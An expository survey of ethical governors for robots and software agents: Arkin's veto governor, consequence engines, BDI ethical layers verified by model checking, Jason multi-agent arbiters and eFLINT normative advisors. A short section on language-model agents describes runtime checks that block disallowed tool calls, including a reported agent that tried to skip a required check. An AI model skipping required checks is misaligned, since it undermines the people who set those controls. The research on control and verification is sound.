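Arkin's group tested the governor on a simulated drone whose controller tried to attack every enemy it identified. When the drone found soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery, the governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counts as a cultural landmark. In another test, an enemy convoy stood near a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor chose a weapon release position that spared both buildings but could have killed the people in the taxi. The weapon statistics and damage limits were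 hypothetical, so the tests show how the rules work but not how well the governor would perform in a war.

The tests also supplied the governor with correct information. If the drone had failed to recognise the cemetery, the governor would not have applied the prohibition. Arkin's group openly assumed that a robot could identify targets accurately in battle. Dennis and Slavkovik note in *Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong* that other work on machine ethics usually makes a similar assumption without stating it. They add that the governor's reasoning is not based on a formal logical theory, so nothing guarantees that its deductions are correct.

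A veto also cannot help when the right response is a new action. Jaeeun Shim and Arkin later adapted the governor to monitor conversations between caregivers and patients with Parkinson's disease, who often cannot show what they feel because they have lost control of their facial muscles. According to Dennis and Fisher, this version checks for signs of trouble, such as raised voices, and responds with a remark or a gesture.

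### Simulating the outcome of each action

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, gave a robot a "consequence engine", which simulates the effects of each possible action on the robot and on anyone nearby. In their example, a person is walking towards a hole and the robot has four possible moves. The engine scores each outcome from 0 for safe to 10 for fatal, with 4 for a low-speed collision:

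| Robot's move | Danger to robot | Danger to human | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Human falls into the hole |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall into the hole |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot collides with human |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Human falls into the hole |

If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses among the moves that are safe for itself. Otherwise, it chooses the move that is least dangerous for the human. Here it moves ahead right and bumps into the human before they reach the hole. A governor with a simple ban on collisions would have vetoed this move, even though no other move could save the human.

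Winfield and colleagues tested the idea with e-pucks, small wheeled robots. One had the consequence engine, and others without it stood in for humans. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so every half-second the robot could simulate about 30 possible moves, each 10 seconds ahead. Each move led to a point on a grid around a virtual hole. To score so many moves, the team replaced the table with a formula that favoured moves towards the robot's goal and, when someone was in danger, towards that person.

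On its own, the robot avoided the hole in every run. With one "human", played by a second robot, it got close enough to trigger the second robot's collision avoidance and turned it away from the hole every time. With two humans heading for the hole at once, it rescued at least one in about 58% of 33 runs and both in 9%. In one of the failures, it failed to choose between them and reached neither in time. Its successes depended on small random differences that put one human in danger first. Winfield and colleagues could have added a rule for choosing between the two, but they thought it needed an ethical justification rather than an engineering one. Winfield (2014) called the robot "minimally ethical" and did not claim that an ethicist would accept it as ethical.

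In this design, the ethical judgement was mixed in with the robot's ordinary choice of moves. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) rebuilt the engine as a separate component that filters the available actions. It keeps the actions that do the least harm to humans and, among these, selects the ones that do the least harm to robots. They proved that, on a simulated 5×5 grid, if the robot could always find a safe path to a human it believed to be in danger, that human never fell into the hole. They could not prove that every human stayed out of the hole, because it sometimes lay between the robot and the person.

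Testing every point on a grid is practical only in a small, simple space. In *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) therefore limited a humanoid robot to at most five options, including three points where it might intercept a human. However, the robot's ordinary controller had to generate those points, so part of the ethical reasoning again happened outside the ethical layer. The layer also combined all the predicted outcomes into one desirability score, which made its decisions harder to explain and verify.

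### A BDI reasoner inside the governor

*On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) addresses both problems. Its ethical layer can propose actions itself, and a BDI reasoner written in Python compares the outcomes without merging them into one score. The BDI reasoner is therefore the governor, and the robot can have a conventional controller.

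The controller turns goals into tasks, such as walking to an object, and tasks into motor actions. The ethical layer sits between the tasks and the motor actions, and it repeats the following steps about once a second:

1. The controller proposes tasks.
2. A simulation module predicts where each task would take the robot and the human. It calculates the human's distance from danger, the robot's distance from danger, the robot's distance from its objective, how far the robot would walk, and how long it would wait at an interception point.
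3. The BDI reasoner checks the human's distance from danger. If it is too short for every task, the reasoner adds a belief that it needs other options. This belief triggers a rule that calls a planner.
4. The planner proposes three points on the human's predicted path: the earliest one that the robot can reach in time and two further along. The simulation module tests these as well.
5. The reasoner compares all the tasks and adds a belief that the best one is the current task. The controller then carries it out.

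Another module, the "ethical black box", records the reasoner's beliefs, the rules it used and the results of its comparisons, so people can later find out why the robot acted as it did.

Bremner and colleagues based the ranking on Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. They chose the laws as a familiar test case and do not recommend them as a code of ethics. The reasoner prefers tasks that:

1. keep the human further from danger;
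2. bring the robot closer to an objective that a human has ordered it to reach;
3. keep the robot further from danger;
4. involve less walking if the human is close to danger, or a longer wait at the interception point if not.

It moves to the next criterion only if two tasks tie. For distances from danger, the comparison uses a threshold:

```
t1 beats t2  if  v(t1) > th > v(t2)
             or  th > v(t1) > v(t2)
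t1 and t2 tie if neither beats the other
```

Here *v(t)* is the human's distance from danger after task *t*, and *th* is the threshold. (The inequalities in the paper's formal definition point the other way, which contradicts its explanation in words. This version follows the explanation.) With a threshold of 1.5 m, tasks that leave the human 2 m and 3 m from danger tie, and the reasoner goes on to consider orders. Below the threshold, any difference in distance decides the choice. A task that leaves the human 1.01 m from danger beats one that leaves them at 1 m, even if it means disobeying an order and putting the robot at greater risk. ν-BDI has the opposite weakness, because it adds scores together and so lets a minor benefit cancel out a serious violation.

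### Robot experiments and verification

Bremner and colleagues tested the layer on a NAO, a small humanoid robot, in a 3 by 2.5 m arena. A second NAO without an ethical layer stood in for the human. Object A was dangerous and object B was safe.

| Experiment | "Human" | Robot's objective | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | Stands still | A, no order | Went to B |
| Obedience | Stands still | A, ordered | Went to A |
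| Save human | Walks towards A | B, no order | Intercepted the human, then went to B |
| Save human and obey | Walks towards A | A, ordered | Intercepted the human, then went to A |
| Save human, extra rules | Walks towards A | B, no order | Intercepted the human later, then went to B |

The third experiment shows how the ranking works. The robot could move to either of the two objects or to any of the three interception points. Moving to either object or to the furthest interception point would have left the human too close to danger. The other two points would have kept the human safe but put the robot at risk, so it chose the one further from the dangerous object.

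The first four experiments left out the fourth criterion. The last experiment included it and also reduced the danger thresholds to 1 m. The robot then picked a later interception point, where it would have more time to wait. It met the human on their path instead of approaching from the side, but much closer to the danger.

The robot behaved as intended in all five experiments. Bremner and colleagues report only one run of each, which they describe as representative of several, so there is no success rate to compare with the 58% from the e-puck trials. The setting also favoured the robot. The stand-in walked at about half the robot's speed and always stopped when the robot came within half a metre, whereas a real person might walk faster and not stop.

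The team then used model checking, a method that searches every possible run of a program, to test whether the reasoner's choices always followed the three laws. The model checker supplied every combination of beliefs and comparison results that the reasoner could receive.

| Law | Time for two tasks | Time for three tasks, with extra assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Human safety | 43 seconds | 64 hours 10 minutes |
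| Obedience | 48 seconds | 72 hours 33 minutes |
| Self-preservation | 52 seconds | 76 hours 19 minutes |

The model had 1,192 states for two tasks and 1,708,076 for three. The team stopped the first attempt with three tasks after it had run for a week without finishing. It included impossible inputs, such as task A being safer than B, B safer than C, and C safer than A. The team ruled these out by assuming that the comparisons were consistent, which made the search small enough to finish. They also proved that the reasoner would always select a task under this assumption, whereas it sometimes selected none without it.

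Bremner and colleagues consider three tasks sufficient for the proofs because the planner adds three. But in the rescue experiments the reasoner compared five tasks, including the two from the controller, and the published results do not directly cover five. The proofs also concern only the reasoner's choice among the predictions it receives. If the simulation wrongly predicts that a human will stop, the human can come to harm even if the reasoner follows all three laws.

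### Why one simulation is not enough

The NAO's simulation module calculates only distances and times. Dennis and Fisher argue that simulation works for safety but not for judging risks to people's free will and autonomy. For privacy, they think simulating the flow of information might be enough on social media, but probably not in a small group such as a family and its health workers.

The rescue experiments illustrate the problem with autonomy. The robot assumed that the human did not know which objects were dangerous, so it treated stopping the human as right. If the person had knowingly accepted the danger, none of the five calculations would have shown that the robot was overriding their choice. Dennis and Fisher give the example of someone who smokes at home. A support robot might check that the person knows the risks and, if so, leave them alone. To do this, it would need to find out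 what the person knows and wants, which it cannot learn by simulating movement.

They therefore propose a governor with several "evidential reasoners", each using a method suited to one ethical feature, such as safety or privacy. The autonomous system sends its options to an "arbiter". The reasoners assess the options and express their findings as logical statements or equations. The arbiter uses these findings to decide and sends the result back to the system. A safety reasoner could still use simulation, while a privacy reasoner could check who is entitled to a piece of information. The proposal also includes a reasoner for politeness, because social norms raise many of the same problems.

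Dividing the work this way lets designers handle different problems separately. The evidential reasoners have to assess the situation quickly. The arbiter has to weigh different kinds of considerations and make its decisions understandable, so Dennis and Fisher recommend writing it in a declarative language, in which programmers state the rules rather than the steps for applying them. Designers could then verify the arbiter separately from the evidence it receives, though that evidence could still be wrong, as it could in Arkin's governor.

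The proposal does not define what counts as a single ethical feature. ETHAN, an earlier BDI system for unmanned aircraft, treated collisions with people and collisions with other aircraft as separate features, although both concern safety. This choice can affect decisions, for example if an arbiter counts violations, because splitting safety into two features could make one accident count twice. Dennis and Fisher had not implemented the architecture in 2018, but Rafael Cardoso and others later built a version in Jason with three types of agent.

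### Checks around language-model agents

Developers now put similar checks around agents that run on large language models. *Soteria* (2026) checks the model's requests to use software tools before they are executed. In one example, an agent handling a cancellation tried to skip a required check. Soteria blocked the request and returned an error listing the actions available at that point, and the model corrected itself over the next two steps. Agent-C, the system in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), applies its check earlier, while the model is producing its response. It replaces the ordinary call to the model with a constrained one that also takes the record of past events as input, so its rules can cover the order in which an agent uses its tools.

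Many programs still rely on a language model to follow instructions. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) examined 5,017 constraints that developers had implemented around calls to language models and found that the programs enforced 78% of them in code. But 67% of the constraints that applied to the prompt were only requests to the model, with no check on whether it complied.

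## A governor made of agents that is asked for advice

Cardoso, Ene and colleagues (2020) presented a first version of Dennis and Fisher's 2018 proposal in a workshop paper, *Ethical Governor Systems viewed as a Multi-Agent Problem*. One of its reasoners simulated physical outcomes and made recommendations about safety, much like Winfield's consequence engine. Another used its own history to recommend how to respect a person's autonomy. An arbiter chose between their recommendations.

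That version worked for only one application. Cardoso, Ferrando and colleagues (2022), in *Implementing Ethical Governors in BDI*, replaced it with a general framework and published the code. Their governor is a group of ordinary Jason agents, and the agent that needs advice sends them messages. Unlike BOID or N-Jason, the framework does not change the BDI reasoning cycle. It also needs no outside software. By contrast, an earlier method by Stephen Cranefield and others, which uses values to choose between plans, needs a separate constraint solver.

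### Three kinds of agent

The "execution agent" carries out the actions that need ethical reasoning, so in a robotics application it is the robot's own agent. Each evidential reasoner suggests an action, and the arbiter decides which suggestions to send back.

A single agent could have done all this work. Cardoso and colleagues used several because it keeps conflicting points of view apart and because a programmer can write each agent by extending a general version of it. The general versions handle communication and contain no information about the application:

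| Agent | Shared code | Code for the application |
|---|---|---|
| Execution agent | Sends requests and receives the answer | When to ask, and how to perform each action |
| Evidential reasoner | Receives requests and sends a suggestion | Which action to suggest in which situation |
| Arbiter | Counts suggestions and applies a selection rule | Which rule to use, and the weight or rank of each reasoner |

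A simplified evidential reasoner shows how the two parts fit together:

```
// shared code, in reasoner.asl
+!request : arbiter(A) & type(T)
   <- !suggest(Action, Statement);
      .send(A, tell, choice(T, Action, Statement)).

// code for one application
{ include("reasoner.asl") }
type(safety).

+!suggest(move_towards, 3)
   : human_near(red) & not robot_near_human.
```

The shared plan responds to a request by posting the goal `!suggest`, and the programmer has to write the plan that achieves it. In this example, the reasoner suggests moving towards a human who is near a red cell, and the 3 is the utility it assigns to that action. The `include` line loads the shared plans into the new agent.

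### From request to answer

When the system starts, every agent in the governor broadcasts its name and role. The arbiter needs this information because it has to know how many suggestions to expect. A decision then takes four steps:

1. The execution agent posts a goal asking for advice. A shared plan sends a request to every evidential reasoner.
2. Each reasoner chooses one action and sends it to the arbiter, along with its own type and a statement in support of the action. The statement can be a utility or a recommendation.
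3. The arbiter stores each suggestion and adds one to a counter. When the last suggestion arrives, it resets the counter and applies its selection rule.
4. The arbiter sends its answer to the execution agent, which has a plan for performing the chosen action.

With *n* reasoners, a decision takes *n* requests, *n* suggestions and one answer, for a total of 2*n* + 1 messages. Two reasoners need 5 messages and four need 9. The total grows slowly because the reasoners never communicate with each other.

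The arbiter could easily miscount suggestions, because Jason can run several intentions at once. If two suggestions arrive together, the arbiter might start processing the second before finishing the first. Both intentions could then read the counter as 0 and set it to 1, and the arbiter would keep waiting for a suggestion it already had. Cardoso and colleagues prevent this by marking the counting plans as atomic.

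The execution agent's request tells the reasoners to adopt a goal. It is not an "ask" message, so it does not suspend the intention that sent it. A programmer who overlooked this could write the marketplace buyer's payment plan as follows:

```
+!pay(Seller, P) : have_money(M) & M >= P
   <- !act(payment);
      transfer(Seller, P).
```

The goal `!act` is complete once the buyer has sent its requests. If the transfer came right after `!act`, the buyer would transfer the money before the arbiter had answered, so the transfer has to go in the plan that runs when the answer arrives.

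The protocol also differs from Dennis and Fisher's proposal, in which reasoners assess options that the system supplies. In the protocol, each reasoner proposes one action of its own, which no other reasoner assesses, and this difference affects the protocol's decisions.

### Choosing the largest weighted utility

The framework comes with two selection rules. Cardoso and colleagues call one of them "utilitarian". Each reasoner *i* attaches a utility *u_i* to its suggestion, and the arbiter multiplies it by that reasoner's weight *m_i*:

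```
score(i) = m_i × u_i
answer   = the suggestion with the highest score
```

If the programmer does not set a weight, the utility stays as it is. The arbiter starts with a best score of 0 and goes through the suggestions, replacing the current best only when it finds a higher score. This means it keeps the first suggestion it looked at in a tie and never selects one with a score of 0 or less.

The arbiter does not add up the support for an action. Suppose three reasoners with equal weights make these suggestions:

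| Reasoner | Suggestion | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Warn the human | 2 |
| Legal | Warn the human | 2 |
| Autonomy | Move away | 3 |

The arbiter chooses to move away because that action has the highest single score, 3. If it added the utilities for each action, it would choose to warn the human, which totals 4 against 3 for moving away. Utilitarians normally judge an action by its total effect on everyone, but this rule selects the action with the highest score from any one reasoner.

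Adding the scores would correct this example but would not help when the best compromise is nobody's first choice. Suppose two reasoners privately value three actions as follows:

| Action | Safety | Autonomy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow closely | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Warn from a distance | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Move away | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The safety reasoner suggests following closely, the autonomy reasoner suggests moving away, and the arbiter never receives the action with the highest total score. It could find that action only if every reasoner scored every option, as in the 2018 proposal.

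Taking the largest score avoids counting a hazard twice when a designer has split safety into two reasoners, but it still depends on all the reasoners using comparable scales. A privacy reasoner that scored its suggestions from 1 to 10 would usually override a safety reasoner that used 1 to 3, unless the programmer chose weights to compensate.

### A robot among radiation cells

Cardoso and colleagues tested this rule in a simulated inspection task. A human walks around a grid, repeatedly visiting a set of goal positions. Some cells have low (yellow), medium (orange) or high (red) radiation, and a robot tries to keep the human out of them. At each step, the robot acts before the human.

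The robot is the execution agent, and it has a safety reasoner and an autonomy reasoner. If the human is near a red cell and the robot is too far away to intervene, the safety reasoner suggests moving towards the human, with a utility of 3. If the robot is close, it suggests a warning. It makes the same suggestions for orange and yellow cells, with lower utilities. When the human is close to the robot and not in danger, the safety reasoner suggests not moving.

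The autonomy reasoner prefers to give the human space. It considers the human annoyed when the robot has been in the same cell or one of the eight neighbouring cells for at least four steps in a row. The count falls again while they are apart. Its suggestions are:

| Robot close to human | State of the human | Suggestion | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Not annoyed | Stay put | 1 |
| No | Annoyed | Stay put | 3 |
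| Yes | In danger, not annoyed | Move away | 1 |
| Yes | Not in danger, not annoyed | Move away | 2 |
| Yes | Annoyed | Move away | 3 |

The two points of view partly overlap. The autonomy reasoner lowers its utility from 2 to 1 when the human is in danger, so its utility already accounts for safety before the arbiter makes any comparison. The reasoner does not make this reduction once the human is annoyed.

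In one configuration, safety has a weight of 1.2 and autonomy a weight of 1.0. Suppose the robot has just stepped away from an annoyed human who is now approaching a red cell. Safety suggests moving towards the human and autonomy suggests staying put, both with a utility of 3. With equal weights, the suggestions would tie, and whether the robot goes to help would depend on the order in which the arbiter reads them. With safety weighted at 1.2, its suggestion wins by 3.6 to 3.

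If all the utilities are whole numbers, a weight of 1.2 only breaks ties. A safety suggestion worth 1 rises to 1.2 and still loses to an autonomy suggestion worth 2, and one worth 2 rises to 2.4 and still loses to one worth 3. The weight would have to be more than 1.5 to reverse a decision between 2 and 3.

Cardoso and colleagues ran the simulation for 200 steps with each set of weights. They recorded the number of warnings, how often the human entered each type of radiation cell, the longest period of annoyance, and how often the arbiter chose each reasoner's suggestion. Giving autonomy more weight made the human more likely to enter radiation cells, especially red cells when autonomy had full control. Giving safety more weight made the robot follow and annoy the human more often but did not reduce the human's exposure to radiation.

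According to Cardoso and colleagues, the extra weight did not help because warnings already had high utilities, so it did not produce any more of them. In the autonomy table, the autonomy reasoner assigns a utility of only 1 when the robot is close to a human who is in danger and not yet annoyed, so a warning with a higher utility wins without any extra weight. The extra weight can only affect decisions that safety would otherwise lose or tie, and many of these concern whether the robot should stay close.

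The human's behaviour also limits how much the arbiter's weights can reduce radiation exposure. After a warning, the simulated human avoids radiation cells if another route exists, but the weights don't affect whether one does. To reduce exposure further, a designer would probably have to change the suggestions themselves, for example by making the safety reasoner issue warnings earlier.

The results can show a developer that a weight does not have the expected effect. They are weaker evidence of the trade-off's size, since they come from a single 200-step run for each set of weights, with a programmed human whose annoyance is a count of steps. The measurements also leave out how long each decision took. If the robot asks for advice at every step, a run involves 1,000 messages, which could delay decisions on a real robot with a slow connection.

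### Yes, no and maybe

The framework's other rule replaces utilities with recommendations. Cardoso and colleagues describe it as a simple form of deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. Each reasoner suggests an action and marks it "yes", "no" or "maybe". The arbiter then applies the following rule:

```
if any suggestion is marked yes:
    send all the suggestions marked yes
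else if any suggestion is marked maybe:
    send the one from the highest-ranked reasoner
else:
    send null
```

If the execution agent receives null, it does nothing. If it receives a single action, it performs that action. If it receives a list, it has to choose for itself, so part of the decision returns to the agent that asked for advice.

Cardoso and colleagues compare this rule to earlier ethical governors, because the arbiter discards some suggestions. However, a "no" is much weaker here than a prohibition in Arkin's governor, which blocks an attack whatever the other constraints require. In the Jason version, a reasoner's "no" applies only to the action that the same reasoner put forward, so a privacy reasoner cannot use it to block a legal reasoner's suggestion to call the authorities. Even if both suggested the same action and one marked it "no", the arbiter would still pass on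 the other's "yes".

The recommendations also do not distinguish permitted actions from required ones. When several actions are marked "yes", the execution agent can safely pick one if they are all merely permitted, but if they are all required, performing only one violates the other requirements.

### A smart home that detects smoke

Cardoso and colleagues test this rule in a scenario set in a family home, where the air conditioning regularly checks the air in every room. It detects tobacco smoke in a teenager's bedroom, and the house, which is the execution agent, asks what to do. The scenario is adapted from a 2019 paper by Beishui Liao, Marija Slavkovik and Leendert van der Torre, who use argumentation to settle such disagreements.

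There are four reasoners, and each can suggest only one action. They rank in the order safety, legal, privacy, reliability:

| Reasoner | Action | "Yes" if | "No" if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Warn the parents | They are at home | They are out and smoking by minors is legal |
| Legal | Warn the authorities | Smoking by minors is illegal, this is not the first time and the parents are out | Smoking by minors is legal |
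| Privacy | Warn the teenager | This is the first time | This is not the first time and the parents are at home |
| Reliability | Log the activity | The log is enabled and there is enough smoke | The log is disabled |

In all other cases, the recommendation is "maybe".

For the published run, Cardoso and colleagues gave the agents no beliefs about the situation. Jason treats anything an agent does not believe as false when it checks a negated condition, so each recommendation follows from missing information:

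| Reasoner | Missing belief | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | That the parents are at home, or that smoking is illegal | No |
| Legal | That smoking is illegal | No |
| Privacy | That the teenager has smoked before | Yes |
| Reliability | That the log is disabled, or that there is enough smoke | Maybe |

The arbiter sends the house the only suggestion marked "yes", and the house warns the teenager. This outcome is reasonable, but it depends on how the program treats missing information. The legal reasoner marks its suggestion "no" because it has no information about the law, and it would do the same if it had information that smoking by minors was legal in that country. If it could report that it lacked information, the house could find out more before acting.

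Cardoso and colleagues used this simulation only to demonstrate the rule. Its four sets of conditions are simple enough to work through by hand, and doing so gives a fuller picture than the single run. Leaving the log aside, the possible outcomes are:

| First time | Parents at home | Smoking by minors | Actions sent to the house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Legal or illegal | Warn the teenager, warn the parents |
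| Yes | No | Legal or illegal | Warn the teenager |
| No | Yes | Legal or illegal | Warn the parents |
| No | No | Illegal | Warn the authorities |
| No | No | Legal | Warn the teenager, as a "maybe" |

The ranking has almost no effect because the arbiter uses it only when no suggestion is marked "yes", which happens only in the last row. In that row, the safety and legal reasoners both return "no", so the ranking can only place privacy above reliability. The two highest ranks never influence a decision, although a developer might assume that ranking safety first would give it priority.

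When several suggestions are marked "yes", the house in this test takes the first one on the list, so on a first offence with the parents at home, the order of the list determines whether it warns the teenager or the parents. Logging makes the problem worse because, if the log is enabled and there is enough smoke, "log the activity" also receives a "yes" in every row. In the fourth row, the house would then either report the teenager to the authorities or only log the event, depending on which came first. In the last row, logging would be the only "yes", so the house would log the smoke and warn no one, even though reliability has the lowest rank.

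A programmer could fix the first problem by having the house choose from the list by rank. Cardoso and colleagues also mention the option of performing every action marked "yes". This would need small changes to the shared code and would suit compatible actions, such as warning the teenager and logging the smoke.

### Limits of the protocol

The developer decides which actions need ethical advice. If the marketplace buyer asks before it transfers money but not before it borrows, the reasoners never evaluate the loan. Arkin's governor checks every lethal action that the controller proposes, but here the execution agent can act without a check. Cardoso and colleagues note that an execution agent could also evaluate the arbiter's choice and decide whether to follow it, although the robot in the radiation test always does.

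The framework serves one execution agent at a time. A suggestion contains the reasoner's type, an action and a statement, but it doesn't identify the request it answers. If two robots shared a safety reasoner and an autonomy reasoner and asked for advice at once, the arbiter would decide after receiving any two suggestions, even if both came from the safety reasoner. Cardoso and colleagues say that small changes would allow more execution agents. The messages would have to include the name of the agent that asked, and the reasoners and arbiter would have to keep the requests apart. The name would not be enough if one agent sent a second request before receiving its first answer, because the arbiter could still confuse the two requests.

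The arbiter also waits for every reasoner before it decides, so it does not overlook a slow safety reasoner. But if a reasoner crashes, or its goal fails because it has no applicable plan for the current situation, it sends no suggestion and the execution agent gets no answer. A time limit would keep the system running, but the designer would have to decide what the arbiter should do without the missing advice. For a robot near a radiation cell, a sensible default might be to issue a warning.

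All the reasoners have to use the same kind of statement, because the arbiter cannot compare a utility of 3 from one with a "yes" from another. Cardoso and colleagues plan to have each reasoner send a formula that includes the reasons for its suggestion and the beliefs behind it. A utilitarian safety reasoner could then work alongside a deontic autonomy reasoner, but the arbiter would need a new way to choose between their suggestions.

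In an invited talk at the 2021 workshop where the team presented the framework, Dennis raised broader open questions, including how to get the information needed to start ethical reasoning, how to reason about sequences of actions and several agents at once, and how much effort it takes to write the ethical rules. Dennis also questioned whether philosophical theories are the right basis for practical systems, since ordinary people act morally without using them much, and suggested responsibilities as an alternative. All four members of the team later worked on responsibilities with Joe Collenette in *Towards Forward Responsibility in BDI Agents* (2023).

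The question about sequences also applies to duties that last beyond one decision. An evidential reasoner can remember facts, as the autonomy reasoner does when it counts the steps the robot has spent near the human. But the shared code has no record of duties, and the governor sends advice only when the execution agent asks for it. Suppose the buyer asks whether it may order from the shop, and the arbiter answers that it may. The shop delivers, and the buyer now has a duty to pay by a certain date, but no part of the governor stores that duty or tells the buyer about it. The programmer could have the buyer ask at regular intervals whether it owes anything, which would take 2*n* + 1 messages each time. A legal reasoner would then need its own record of orders, deliveries and payments to answer correctly.

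## An advisor that tracks duties and sends notifications

A normative advisor keeps a record of duties, which an ethical governor does not. Mohajeri Parizi, van Binsbergen and colleagues introduced the design for multi-agent systems (MAS) in *A Modular Architecture for Integrating Normative Advisors in MAS* (2022), and Mohajeri Parizi refined it in his 2024 thesis. The agent that uses an advisor, called its parent, reports events to it, such as an offer or a payment. The advisor works out how each event changes the parties' legal positions and notifies the parent when a duty begins or ends.

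Mohajeri Parizi gives several reasons for keeping this work outside the parent. Norms come from many sources that may conflict, and a designer can change one source more easily if it has its own component. Researchers also disagree about how best to represent norms, so designers need to be able to try different reasoners. Finally, most norms describe a whole social system, and only a small part of them matters to any one agent at a given moment.

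### A norm reasoner in place of a belief base

Both the parent and the advisor are BDI agents. Mohajeri Parizi wrote them in AgentScript, a language very close to AgentSpeak, using the ASC2 (AgentScript Cross-Compiler) framework. ASC2 lets programmers replace an agent's components, including its belief base, without rewriting the rest. In an advisor, a norm reasoner replaces the belief base and stores the institutional state, which is the record of the duties, powers and other normative facts that currently hold.

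The advisor's cycle resembles that of a Jason agent:

1. If an incoming event adds or removes a fact, the advisor passes it straight to the norm reasoner. If it is a goal or a question, it joins the event queue.
2. The advisor takes an event from the queue and selects a plan for it in the usual way, but checks the contexts of plans against the institutional state. A context can test whether a fact holds, whether an act is enabled or whether someone has violated a duty.
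3. If the plan changes a fact or performs an act, the advisor sends the change to the norm reasoner.
4. The norm reasoner updates the institutional state and returns the resulting changes to the advisor as new events.

An ordinary belief base raises events only when the agent gains or loses a belief. The norm reasoner also raises them when a duty begins or ends, when an act becomes enabled or disabled, and when a violation occurs. The advisor's plans determine what happens next. Mohajeri Parizi's sample script has six plans, which look like this with the variables renamed:

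```
// answer questions
+?permitted(Act) : enabled(Act) => #respond(true).
+?permitted(Act) => #respond(false).

// record acts
+!perform(Act) : enabled(Act) => #perform(Act).
+!perform(Act) => #tell(Parent, failed(Act)).

// report changes in duties
+duty(D) => #tell(Parent, D).
-duty(D) => #untell(Parent, D).
```

In AgentScript, `=>` comes before the body of a plan and `#` comes before an action. The action `#tell` sends an ordinary "tell" message, and `#untell` removes the belief that message added. The script notifies the parent of every change in a duty, but it has no plans for violations or newly enabled acts, so the parent is not notified of those. A programmer who wanted such notifications would add a plan for each kind.

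*eFLINT* (van Binsbergen, Liu and colleagues, 2020) described a simpler forerunner of the advisor, called a "normative actor". Normative actors inform both the holder and the claimant when a duty begins or someone violates it, and both the performer and the recipient when an act becomes enabled. An advisor reports to its parent instead, and the programmer can use its plans to decide what it reports.

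### The norm language eFLINT

The norm reasoner in the published implementation runs eFLINT, a language for writing norms that a computer can execute. The name abbreviates "executable FLINT", after an earlier notation in which legal experts record their interpretation of a text. eFLINT programs declare four kinds of things:

| Kind | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | Something that can be true or false | The shop is a seller |
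| Act | Something an actor does to a recipient, with normative effects | Accepting an offer |
| Duty | Something a holder owes to a claimant | Owing the shop 5 |
| Event | A change that no actor performs | The passage of time |

Acts and duties correspond to Hohfeld's pairs: an enabled act is a power of its actor over its recipient, and a duty gives its claimant a claim. Part of the sale norms can be written like this:

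```
Act accept                       // power and liability
  Actor buyer  Recipient seller
  Related to item, price
  Creates duty_to_pay(), duty_to_deliver(), pay(), deliver()

Act pay                          // ends the debt
  Actor buyer  Recipient seller
  Related to price
  Terminates duty_to_pay()

Duty duty_to_pay                 // duty and claim
  Holder buyer  Claimant seller
  Related to price
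```

The empty brackets mean that eFLINT fills in the values from the act. If the buyer accepts the shop's offer of a book for 5, `duty_to_pay()` becomes `duty_to_pay(buyer, shop, 5)`. Accepting also enables the acts of paying and delivering. eFLINT stores acts and duties as facts, so one act can give someone a duty or a new power by making a fact true.

Van Binsbergen, Esterhuyse and Müller (2026), in *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language*, define the main terms for the current version. An act is enabled if it holds in the current state and all its preconditions are true. A duty is violated if it is in force and at least one of its violation conditions is true. When someone performs act *A*, the state changes as follows:

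```
base'  = (base − terminated(A)) ∪ created(A)
state' = base' + everything the derivation rules add

new    = state' − state
ended  = state − state'
```

Here *base* contains the facts that earlier steps made true directly, and *state* also includes the facts that follow from them. The last two lines give the changes that the advisor receives as events. If an act both creates and terminates the same fact, creation takes priority, so the fact remains true.

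An agent can break a rule by performing an act that is not enabled or by leaving a duty unfulfilled. In a 2020 example from Van Binsbergen and colleagues, a child, Bob, has the power to ask his mother, Alice, for help with his homework, and asking gives her a duty to help. Alice helps only after the homework is due, so the story is not "duty-compliant", but it is "action-compliant" because every act in it was enabled.

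### Deriving consequences before anyone asks

Each advisor sends requests to its own eFLINT server. A request can create or terminate a fact, or "obfuscate" it, which removes its truth value. It can also trigger an act or event, submit a query, or add to the norms. A request can carry temporary information, such as the current time, which overrides the stored facts for that request only.

After an update, the server returns all the facts that changed, including those that changed only because of a derivation rule. It also lists the duties that began, ended or became violated, and the acts that became enabled or disabled. A query returns an answer and does not change the state.

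Most BDI agents instead derive facts only when a plan needs them. Suppose a buyer kept track of its debts with a rule in Prolog, on which many belief bases are modelled:

```
owes(Buyer, Seller, Price) :-
    accepted(Buyer, Seller, Item, Price),
    \+ paid(Buyer, Seller, Item).
```

Under the rule, a buyer owes the price of an item it has accepted and not paid for. If a plan runs a query to check whether the buyer owes the shop 5, Prolog works backwards from the query to the stored facts. Without such a query, Prolog never derives the debt. Storing `accepted(buyer, shop, book, 5)` would raise an event for the acceptance but none for the resulting debt, so a plan triggered by `+owes(...)` would never run.

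eFLINT works forwards. After each update, it applies its rules to the known facts until nothing new follows, and then reports the differences. This allows the advisor to notify its parent of a duty that the parent never asked about. It also means that the reasoner derives many facts that no one uses.

This extra work can take a long time. Van Binsbergen, Esterhuyse and Müller say that the standard interpreter is too slow for anything beyond basic examples when other software uses it as a service. They compared it with a newer version that translates eFLINT into Clingo, a fast logic solver, using 1,543 lines of rules for a Dutch data-sharing platform. The standard interpreter took 19.5 seconds on a scenario with 49 statements and 15.5 seconds on a simpler one, while the Clingo version took 3.7 and 0.5 seconds. The delay for each notification would be shorter than these totals, because an advisor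 would load its rules only once.

However, the Clingo version cannot yet replace the standard interpreter in an advisor. It takes the norms and the whole scenario at the start, whereas an advisor receives events one at a time. A programmer could resubmit the full history after each event, but each update would then take longer than the last.

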